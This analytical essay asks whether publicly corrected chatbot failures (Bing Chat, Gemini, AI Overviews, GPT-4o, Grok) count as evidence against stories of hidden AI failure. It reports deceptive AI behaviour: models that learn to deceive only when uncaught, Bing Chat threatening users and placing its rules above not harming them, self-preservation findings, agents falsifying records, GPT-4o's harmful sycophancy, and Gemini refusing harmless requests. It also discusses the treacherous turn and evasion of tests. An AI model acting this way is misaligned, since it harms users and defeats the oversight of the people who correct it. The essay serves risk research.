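Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count how many of those fish are marked. The same method can estimate how many failures have gone unseen if two teams search independently. If one team finds 40 failures and the other finds 30, with 12 in common, then the second team found 30% of the first team's failures. If it also found 30% of all failures, there are about 100 in total. Together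 the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so about 42 remain that neither has seen.

This method underestimates the total when both teams miss the same kind of failure. Suppose there are another 100 failures that look like good work to anyone who reads the output. Neither team finds any of them, so the overlap is still 12 and the estimate is still 100, even though the total is now 200. More generally, if the failures that one team finds easily are also easy for the other, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low, but if the teams deliberately look for different things, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. Users and journalists are a poor pair of teams because both notice what is shocking or funny. Pairing users with researchers who examine a model's internal workings would be better, because the researchers might catch a failure that looks fine on the surface.

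### When past corrections are a guide to future ones

Even if people had found every past failure, it wouldn't follow that they will fix the next ones. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if a process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we began with no idea of its success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After 50 corrections in a row, that is 51 ÷ 52, or 98%, but the probability that the next 50 attempts all succeed is 51 ÷ 101, or about half. Fifty corrections therefore give us good reason to expect developers to fix the next failure, but little reason to expect that they will never miss one. The remaining half is not the probability of a catastrophe, because most missed failures will do limited harm. But the objection still depends on developers correcting every failure that could become irreversible.

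Laplace's rule also assumes that all the trials are alike, but failures differ in how much time people have to correct them. People correct a failure in time if *d* + *r* < *T*, where *d* is the detection lag, *r* is the repair time, and *T* is the time between the start of the failure and the point where nobody can reverse it. When a chatbot insults someone, *d* and *r* may be a few days each, and *T* is so long that it hardly matters. The public record therefore provides evidence about *d* and *r* for overt failures, but almost none about cases in which *T* is short.

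Three kinds of change could make past corrections a bad guide to future ones. A more capable system can find ways to score well that its raters don't notice, which lengthens *d*. A more autonomous system acts without waiting for approval, and it may copy itself or run equipment, which shortens *T*. And if people no longer understand the system's work, they may see a failure without recognizing it, so *d* has no upper limit. Where none of this has changed much, as when a slightly better chatbot replaces an older one for the same customers, a long run of successful corrections is good evidence that the next failure will be corrected too.

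*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that AI may improve faster than markets, institutions and technical safety work can adapt. It sees some truth in the view that safety will "take care of itself" because people will pay for more of it as they put AI to more critical uses. In the notation above, *r* includes the time it takes to pass a law or invent a method, which can be years.

### Why a good test result may mean little

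In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, wishes that AI safety were like car safety. Companies crash test cars, and the results give a fairly good idea of what would happen on the road. Drivers try out new models in quiet areas, where they will probably notice a faulty steering wheel. If a defect is missed, the usual worst case is a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gives four reasons why AI may not work like this, each with an analogy.

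Karnofsky imagines that developers see early signs of deception in their models, change the training, and then find fewer incidents. The models may have become less deceptive, or better at deceiving. They may also have learned to judge when they would get caught, and now deceive only when they wouldn't. Karnofsky notes that this last result could be useful if auditors were good enough to make getting caught likely in almost every situation. Lance Armstrong is an analogy for deception that goes undetected. He won the Tour de France seven times while the authorities were catching many of his competitors for doping. More than five years after his last win, an investigation found that he had been doping too, with a very sophisticated operation to hide it.

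A fall in known incidents should barely change the odds. Its likelihood ratio is close to one, because we would expect the fall whether training had made the models honest or better at hiding misbehavior. Karnofsky borrows another analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can give candidates a trial task, but both those who want to help and those who want to steal the company will do it well.

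Karnofsky next uses the analogy of King Lear, whose two elder daughters flattered him while he was deciding who would inherit his kingdom and showed their contempt once they had it. This is the worry Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Karnofsky adds that no one can test for it cleanly, because people are still in charge during a test. This is the most serious difficulty for the argument from past corrections, since developers made all of those corrections while they were in control.

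Karnofsky's other two analogies concern capability. He compared studying the AI systems of the time to testing medicines only on mice, because those systems could hardly deceive their supervisors. He compared preparing for systems far beyond human ability to preparing to meet extraterrestrials. The first problem has eased since he wrote, because models now falsify records, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and researchers can study that behaviour. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky said the field now has plenty of concrete work for people with all kinds of skills. This supports the objection, since developers can practise on real examples before the stakes are highest, but it doesn't help with the King Lear problem.

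### Where trial and error stops working

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, starts from the method Decker praises in aviation, in which engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he accepts that we will probably survive if this method works for AI alignment. He concludes that AI kills us mostly in worlds where the method breaks down for some reason, and that people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those worlds.

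This is good advice about where to work, but it isn't evidence of how likely those worlds are. Everyone who dies in a plane crash was on a flight that went wrong, but nearly all flights land safely. Wentworth's evidence that those worlds are likely is his account of how the method breaks down.

In Wentworth's simplest case, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard shows fewer of them while customers' experience gradually gets worse. Wentworth thinks RLHF does the same thing, fixing some problems and making the remaining ones harder to see. He stresses that this requires only raters who systematically overlook some mistakes, not a clever or scheming model.

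His other cases involve no concealment. In one, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it and publishes the plans. They never ask whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb, though the AI would have answered truthfully. In another, a medieval lord watches a stranger make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another that the ritual lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, however long they debate. The historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run better but harmed people slowly. No laboratory test would have caught the harm, because the test would have had to run for decades on a large population.

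Wentworth asks whether his argument proves too much, since organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that problems do stay hidden, often until a disaster, and that we are still here only because twentieth-century technology could not easily wipe us out. That is a reasonable answer about extinction, but it concedes some of the other side's case, because societies do eventually find many hidden problems, including leaded petrol, and can learn from the disasters they survive.

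Trial and error can also partly work. Feedback is quick and reliable in some fields and slow and noisy in others, and researchers can sometimes restate a problem to test part of it on a small scale. The record since 2022 also counts a little against the strongest form of Wentworth's claim about RLHF, that training on human ratings hides problems very effectively, because models trained that way have kept failing in front of millions of people. His weaker claim, that the remaining problems are harder to see, is still open, because a list of visible failures can't test it.

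### Carlsmith on correction

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (released April 2021, updated May 2022), treats correction as a separate stage. The report concerns systems that make plans, understand how power over people works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or business strategy. Some of these systems might seek power that nobody meant them to have, and Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice this and stop it. Correction is easy if a laboratory sees its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, but much harder if the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

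He expects warning shots. Weak systems are easier to correct, and they are more likely to misbehave where people will catch them because they are worse at predicting what people will notice. But for the most worrying kind of failure, in which a system behaves well during tests while planning to seek power later, he counts something as a warning only if it comes from a system that can tell a test from real use. In a footnote, he says he doesn't think false information from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, qualifies. By that standard, most chatbot failures since 2022 were not warnings about the danger in the quiet failure stories, and correcting them is no evidence that the danger has gone away.

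Carlsmith quotes an opposing view from Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance. Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and would presumably stop building systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways. Carlsmith finds this too optimistic for several reasons. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. A system penalised for lying may, like the child in Alexander's example, learn only to avoid getting caught, and it also learns from the penalties which lies people detect.

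Like Kokotajlo, Carlsmith thinks that more capable systems will give fewer warnings, because they can foresee what people would catch. A system may need much the same understanding to see the benefits of power as to avoid getting caught, so the period of clumsy, open attempts to gain power could be very short even if AI progresses gradually. Finally, cautious people may know that the systems are dangerous and watch others use them anyway. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments discussed it at a high level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus was forming by the 1980s, but emissions continued.

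One of his footnotes describes an experiment in which correction taught concealment without any planning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop mutations from making his simulated organisms reproduce faster. After each mutation, his program moved the organism to an isolated test area, measured its reproduction rate and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test area and stop reproducing there. Ofria then randomised the test conditions to make them harder to recognise. Certain tasks sped up reproduction, and the organisms began doing these only some of the time, so some passed the test and kept getting faster. We know about both tricks because Ofria found them. The case supports Carlsmith's point that penalties can teach concealment, as well as Garfinkel's point that people notice it.

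Carlsmith thinks that after a major incident, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws, and states might even agree to ban certain systems. There are precedents. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to use much less nuclear power, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and nobody clones people. He thinks such responses, along with better technical methods, "could well be enough to avert catastrophe". They might fail if AI improves too fast for people to gain experience, or if safe systems cost more or do less than risky ones, so that careful developers lose to careless ones. A treacherous turn could also come years after a system's release.

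Assuming that such systems are feasible and people have strong reasons to build them, he gave a 40% probability that building them safely would be much harder than building unsafe ones that people would still want to use. He went no higher partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems in advance. In May 2022 he put the overall probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%.

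### What forecasters said would change their minds

The likelihood ratios in the first example were invented. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the closest thing to real ones. The researchers, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and asked how particular events would change their estimates. Eleven were sceptical about AI risk, including nine "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and included AI safety researchers. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

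The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The definition of existential catastrophe required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it excluded a future in which people survive but have lost all influence, as in Part I of Christiano's 2019 post.

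Participants also estimated the risk if a given event happened by 2030, and the researchers calculated the risk this implied if it did not. The table shows the median answers to the questions most relevant to visible failures. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not be consistent with each other as one person's beliefs would be.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk by 2100 if it happens | Risk by 2100 if it does not |
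|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | Concerned | 30% | 30% | 18% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| AI kills large numbers of people in two separate events, the later one worse (about an hour's thought) | Concerned | 5% | 17% | 23% |
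| | Sceptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

The question about disabling a system describes a corrected failure, since developers see dangerous behaviour and act on it. In both groups, the median risk is about 1.7 times as high if the event happens as if it doesn't. The participants seem to have thought that what they would learn about AI from the event outweighed the reassurance of seeing developers respond. If that is right, a corrected failure can raise the probability of a quiet failure story, depending on what failed, since an invented court case reveals much less about a system's aims than an attempt to gain power does.

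The two groups would change their estimates in opposite directions if the deadly events happened. The sceptics would raise theirs thirteenfold, because they doubted both that AI would be so dangerous by 2030 and that society would respond so badly. The concerned group's median would fall, perhaps because they expected disasters on this scale to frighten governments into acting. But when they answered a question with the same label in about ten minutes, their median rose from 23% to 37%. These figures are only a rough guide, because each group had eleven people and the concerned group's result reversed.

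The median participant in either group would not have changed their estimate if researchers published four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing goals such as gaining resources as a step towards other goals. One concerned participant explained that this would not be very hard to demonstrate. Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. For sceptics, this was superforecasters becoming more worried, and for the concerned group, it was well-known alignment researchers becoming less worried.

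The question about METR was the best one for bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that its answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. They did not ask how several events together would change people's minds, which matters here because the record since 2022 is a combination of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* mentions a sister project, Conditional Trees, which uses AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of such linked probabilities.

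A commenter on that summary argued that when a long argument fails to change the views of people chosen for their good forecasts, that is a strong sign the argument is weak. Such a failure is some evidence of weakness, but most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knows how well the skill applies to forecasts for 2100.

### Can any evidence count against the stories?

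Critics can object that a story compatible with both visible and invisible failures is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can read public chatbot failures as the early phase and the absence of such failures as a sign that they are now hidden. Garfinkel's observation that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse gives this objection some force. He thinks it is reasonable, on first hearing of several of these risks, to give something like a 10% probability that they lead to disaster by default, and a story that nobody can test will keep whatever probability it started with.

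But a story can be compatible with an observation without predicting it. The probabilities that a story implies for all the possible outcomes must add up to one, so a story vague enough to fit several outcomes can't make all of them highly probable. Suppose visible and hidden failures each had a probability of 0.5 if the story is true, and visible failures had a probability of 0.95 if it is false. Observing visible failures would then reduce the story's odds by nearly half.

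Nobody can consistently expect to become more confident whatever happens. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% when this happens, she must lower it to 15.7% when it does not, because her present estimate has to be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Similarly, a supporter of the quiet failure stories who took each chatbot scandal as confirmation would have to treat a year without scandals as evidence against those stories.

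Several observations would lower the probability of the stories:

- The detection lag stays the same or shrinks while models take on longer tasks with less supervision.
- Auditors find nearly all the subtle failures that colleagues have secretly planted for them, and continue to do so as models improve. This would measure the detection rate directly, although real failures may be harder to find than planted ones.
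- New ways of searching, such as examining a model's internal workings, turn up few failures that ordinary monitoring had missed.
- After developers correct a model for one kind of deception, it also behaves well in situations where it has good reason to think that nobody is checking.
- The people who approve important AI decisions can explain why they are sound, without simply pointing to good results.
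- Companies or governments shut down AI systems that they depend on, at real cost, when somebody demonstrates harm. This would count mainly against Critch's production web.

A defender could answer each corrected failure by saying that AI is not yet capable enough for the bad phase to begin. That answer is legitimate once or twice, but if defenders keep giving it, no corrected failure can count against their story. They can avoid this by saying in advance at what level of capability they expect the bad phase to begin, and how confident they are.

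Suppose the reader in the illustrative example, now at 17%, predicts whether detection lags will have grown by the time AI systems routinely carry out month-long projects. She puts the chance at 70% if the story is true and 20% if it is false. If the lags do grow, her probability for the story rises to about 42%. If they don't, it falls to about 7%. Either result would move her much further than the whole record of corrected chatbot failures did.

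## Chatbot failures that the public found

The best-known visible failures are scandals about particular chatbots. Five of them involved Microsoft's Bing Chat (February 2023), the image generator in Google's Gemini (February 2024), Google's AI Overviews (May 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o (April 2025) and xAI's Grok (July 2025). Each time, people outside the company noticed the problem and the company responded within days or weeks, but some corrections fixed much more than others.

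### Bing Chat

Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, on 7 February 2023, according to a timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024), by the software developer Simon Willison. It ran on an OpenAI model and could search the web during a conversation. Microsoft gave people access gradually from a waiting list, and within about a week users were posting alarming conversations.

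*Bing* (Willison, 2023) collects several failures that users found in Bing Chat. When one user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, the chatbot replied that the film had not come out yet because the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and wrote, "You have not been a good user." Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had published the chatbot's confidential instructions, which gave its internal name as Sydney. When he asked what it thought of him, it looked him up, found his posts, called him a potential threat, and said its rules were "more important than not harming you".

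Reporters got similar results. GeekWire reported that Bing Chat declared its love for Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who wrote that the conversation unsettled him so deeply he couldn't sleep. In another conversation that thezvi lists, it compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a 1990s murder.

On 15 February, in the first-week instalment of *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft attributed the trouble to conversations of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about what it was answering, and to the model's tendency to copy the user's tone. The company said most people would never see this because it took a lot of prompting. That understated the problem, since the *Avatar* argument began with an ordinary question about cinema times. Arvind Narayanan called it disingenuous to suggest that the failures were just a matter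 of tone.

Days later, Microsoft announced in another instalment of *The new Bing & Edge* a cap of five exchanges per conversation and 50 per user per day. It soon raised the conversation limit to six and adjusted replies that had seemed "defensive or adversarial". Further increases had brought that limit to 15 by the time Windows Central published *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

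A cap on conversation length ends a conversation before the model starts to misbehave, but it doesn't change the model. Raising the cap can therefore test whether other changes have worked. But 15 exchanges was only the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble, so raising the cap to 15 gave little evidence that they had.

The failure may also have begun well before the scandal. Commenters on *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* quoted tweets by Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft. He said that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with no complaints of this kind. The underlying model had changed during that year, so earlier versions may have behaved better. But the blogger Gwern Branwen, whose analysis thezvi reproduced, mentioned reports from late November 2022 of a prototype in India that seemed even worse. If those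 reports were accurate, the failure went undetected for more than two months, until after American journalists had access.

### How people read Bing Chat at the time

One reader of thezvi's post later complained that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had ever explained what went wrong, so outsiders had to guess.

Gwern guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. In his account, Microsoft was racing to beat Google and had about two and a half months after ChatGPT's release, too little time to set up training on human ratings. So it took an early version of GPT-4 and trained it briefly on sample conversations. Such a model imitates all kinds of people who write online. It stays friendly in a friendly conversation, but it also continues an argument once one starts, and it has not been trained to calm down. Gwern later added that this had been confirmed. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that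 OpenAI had warned Microsoft to train the model more before releasing it.

Karnofsky tended to agree. He thought Bing Chat was probably acting out a kind of story it had seen, and doubted that it had developed goals of its own. He suspected that it had received less of the training that makes chatbots polite, which "could be straightforward to fix". He worried that companies were racing to build larger models without knowing what went on inside them, so nobody could be sure why this one behaved as it did. He expected Bing Chat to become less weird, and warned that this "might even provide false reassurance", because changing how a model behaves is easy and may not be enough.

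In *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, Hubinger argued that the chatbot was misaligned and expressed surprise at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI had trained it. He also raised the "scary hypothesis" that failures like these might be harder to remove from larger models, as Bing Chat was reportedly based on a larger model than ChatGPT. He cited an earlier paper he co-wrote, which found that larger models more often expressed a desire for self-preservation and power. A commenter pointed out that the paper covered only models acting as an assistant, and another replied that Bing Chat was doing exactly that.

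If Gwern was right, Microsoft had left out a known remedy, so this case gives little support to the scary hypothesis. The failure was not evidence that the remedy stops working on larger models. For the same reason, the repair is limited evidence that developers could fix a fault that persists after every known remedy, which would be much harder than adding a step that a competitor already uses.

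John Wentworth questioned whether most of the published conversations showed misalignment. A model can write "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without containing any process that is planning to kill anyone, because the words may be unrelated to what the model is computing. He would count text as misalignment if it caused harm or if the model had optimised it to cause harm, such as text that led someone to commit suicide. By this standard, Bing Chat did little damage, although its messages sounded dangerous.

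80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* (2023) treated the episode mainly as limited evidence of how careful large corporations would be. In *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person hoped that the chatbot's threats would teach the public how AI might manipulate people. Someone replied that some people would instead conclude, "They shut that down, nothing to worry about".

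Microsoft could restrict its chatbot but not withdraw the conversations that people had published. Gwern expected Bing's searches to retrieve descriptions of Sydney and feed them back into the chatbot. He also expected later models to learn the character from news stories and screenshots. About a year and a half later, a comment in the same thread listed reports of Sydney-like personas in Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The commenter thought both might come from the original conversations, which is plausible but hard to prove.

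### Google's images and search summaries

Google added a tool to Gemini for creating images of people at the start of February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes how users found that it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google switched off images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launch, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

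In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes for the failure. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, because users anywhere in the world might ask for a picture of footballers, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Both faults were side effects of attempts to prevent other failures. Switching the feature off stopped the failure but did not by itself fix either fault. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the tool returned, but did not promise an end to embarrassing or offensive results.

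AI Overviews are language-model summaries that appear above Google's search results. Google made them available to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and people soon shared examples that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google explained in *AI Overviews* that hardly anyone had previously asked how many rocks to eat. Almost the only page on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software firm had republished, and the model summarised it faithfully. The glue suggestion came from a joke on a discussion forum.

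Google kept AI Overviews running and made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and forum posts, and fewer summaries for types of query where they had not helped. These changes do more than deleting one bad answer would, because they also affect questions that nobody has asked yet. But they mostly restrict which sources the model uses and when it answers. If the underlying weakness is that the model cannot recognise a joke, a joke that gets through can still lead to a bad answer.

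Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake, and that the dangerous advice in some of them, about leaving dogs in cars or smoking during pregnancy, had never appeared. So a public record of failures can include fake ones as well as miss real ones.

### Grok

xAI's Grok answers questions in public on the social network X. Late on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code around it, and over the next 16 hours Grok praised Hitler, attacked people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Users on X posted screenshots. xAI deleted the posts, took Grok offline for a time and apologised at the end of the week. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the company's explanation, which was that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones.

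Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave other explanations. On 9 July he said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. Three days later he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix its politics through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes his complaint of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Removing the outdated code was a complete repair if that code was the whole cause, but not if the model had also learned from its training data to produce such posts readily. In that case, the code had only exposed the problem. Both explanations could be partly true.

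Grok's history makes a complete repair less likely. Madison Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes three earlier incidents that year. In February, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change. In May, Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes, and also questioned how many Jews the Nazis had killed. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit for the South African replies, promised to stop staff from changing the prompt without review, and began publishing it.

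In early July, xAI itself told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. A review process designed to stop rogue employees doesn't block instructions the company wants. Publishing the prompt did help, because reporters could see the new wording and suggest it as a cause. Each correction dealt with the latest incident, and Grok failed again a few months later for a slightly different reason.

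### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people excessively. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

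OpenAI's early view was that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. When it trains a model by reinforcement learning, it scores each answer with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weights on these signals determine which answers the training favours. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's data and its memory of past conversations. Together, OpenAI thought, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

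An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has a fifth of the weight, the honest answer wins:

honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74
flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If approval has two fifths of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each shift a fifth of the weight towards approval would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

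OpenAI had several chances to catch this before release. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general conversation, and the results were good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

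In the remaining check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt. Some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable figures instead, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) praised the company's candour but thought its biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

OpenAI said that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The New York Times reported a much clearer warning. According to The Decoder's summary of that reporting, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Managers approved it anyway, because people who tried it came back to ChatGPT more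 often. If this is right, OpenAI detected the failure before release, and the three days it took to respond afterwards reflect its willingness to act more than its ability to notice.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good. It also planned to run trials with volunteers and announce small updates more fully. These changes alter the process that let the update through, but they do not remove the incentive to train on what users like.

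### Why these failures surfaced quickly

The table sets out the five cases.

| Case | Start | Who noticed | Correction | Cause, according to the developer | Recurrence or later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023, perhaps earlier in India | Users and reporters, within about a week | Short limit on conversations, later loosened | Long conversations confused the model; it copied users' tone | Reports of similar personas in other chatbots in 2024 |
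| Gemini images | Early February 2024 | Users | Google switched off images of people on 22 February | Tuning for variety ignored context; the model became too cautious | Google could not promise that offensive results would stop |
| AI Overviews | May 2024 | People on social media | More than a dozen technical changes; the feature stayed on | Nonsensical questions, satire, forum jokes and misread pages | Google expected some oddities to continue |
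| GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | Users and OpenAI; some testers had doubts before release | New prompt on 27 April; rollback from 28 April | Several changes together, including a new signal from user feedback, weakened the main reward signal | The restored version had sycophancy problems too |
| Grok | 7 July 2025 | Users on X | xAI deleted posts, took Grok offline and removed code | Outdated code let extremist posts influence it | Fourth incident of 2025 |

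In every case the failure was visible in the output itself. People needed no special access or training to recognize a threat or see that a Viking looked wrong, and a screenshot was enough to convince others. The large number of users also made exposure more likely. If each user has a probability *p* of noticing a failure and posting it, the probability that at least one of *N* users does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, a trial with 500 people has about a 0.5% chance of exposing the failure, while a release to a million people is almost certain to expose it. This is one reason why public use keeps finding failures that tests miss, as OpenAI says in defence of releasing models gradually.

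A large audience helps much less when *p* is close to zero, which happens when the output looks like good work or pleases the reader. Satisfaction figures are a poor substitute for someone noticing a failure, because a few terrible answers hardly affect an average over millions and flattery raises it. In the week when Bing Chat was threatening people, Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given Bing's AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. Google said that people were more satisfied with searches that included AI Overviews, and OpenAI's A/B test favoured the sycophantic model.

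These cases became famous because people found them quickly and could easily understand them. This is an extreme form of selection by detectability, so their short detection lags are unsurprising, and nobody can calculate from them how often models fail. Company figures do not provide that rate either. Google found breaches of its content policy on fewer than one in seven million distinct queries with an AI Overview, but an answer can be silly or false without breaching that policy.

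Case reports are also weak evidence about causes and recurrence. The developers supplied most of the explanations, and outsiders could check very little of them. After a scandal, a milder version of the same behaviour may go unreported, so a lack of press coverage does not mean that a repair has worked. Finding out what happened later takes unusual persistence, and among these five cases reporters came closest to doing so with GPT-4o.

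### GPT-4o after the rollback

Some of the trouble with GPT-4o began before the April update. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT and felt it understood them as no person could. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe these emails as one of the first signs of trouble. The same month, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown" involving ChatGPT, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.

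That article also reports that Anthony Tan, a software developer in Toronto, spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward after ChatGPT persuaded him that he was living in a simulation. A New York accountant came to believe the same thing in May, after weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. He asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he fully believed he could, and ChatGPT told him he would not fall. His delusion lifted after he asked follow-up questions.

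OpenAI was slow to see how widespread such conversations were. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. In its May 2025 account of the update, OpenAI wrote that people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

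Adam Raine died in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI over his death. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that OpenAI faced five lawsuits by the time the New York Times published its investigation that November. If the parents are right about the chatbot's part in their son's death, his case is much closer to Wentworth's example of real misalignment than anything Bing Chat wrote.

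Individual cases cannot show how much of this harm the model caused. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so some would have had a crisis while using it regardless of what it wrote, and people who are becoming unwell may seek out long conversations. The accountant's weeks of conversation may also have overlapped with the few days when the April update was live. But OpenAI released that update in late April, so it cannot have caused the emails and the complaint from March.

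The rollback therefore seems to have removed only the most conspicuous sycophancy. OpenAI restored a March version that had sycophancy problems of its own, according to The Decoder. It also removed the thumbs-up signal it had just added, but the model had already learned from earlier rounds of training in which agreeable answers scored well. People shared screenshots of the extravagant praise for bad ideas because they were funny. When a chatbot agrees a little too readily for three weeks, no single line looks outrageous, and the only person who reads the whole conversation may be the user it has persuaded.

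OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many paying customers had grown attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought it back within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 stricter safeguards, but in October it also reintroduced a warmer tone and a choice of personalities. Premise 2 of the objection, that developers have commercial reasons to fix failures, holds for insults and absurd praise but is much weaker for gentle sycophancy that people will pay to keep.

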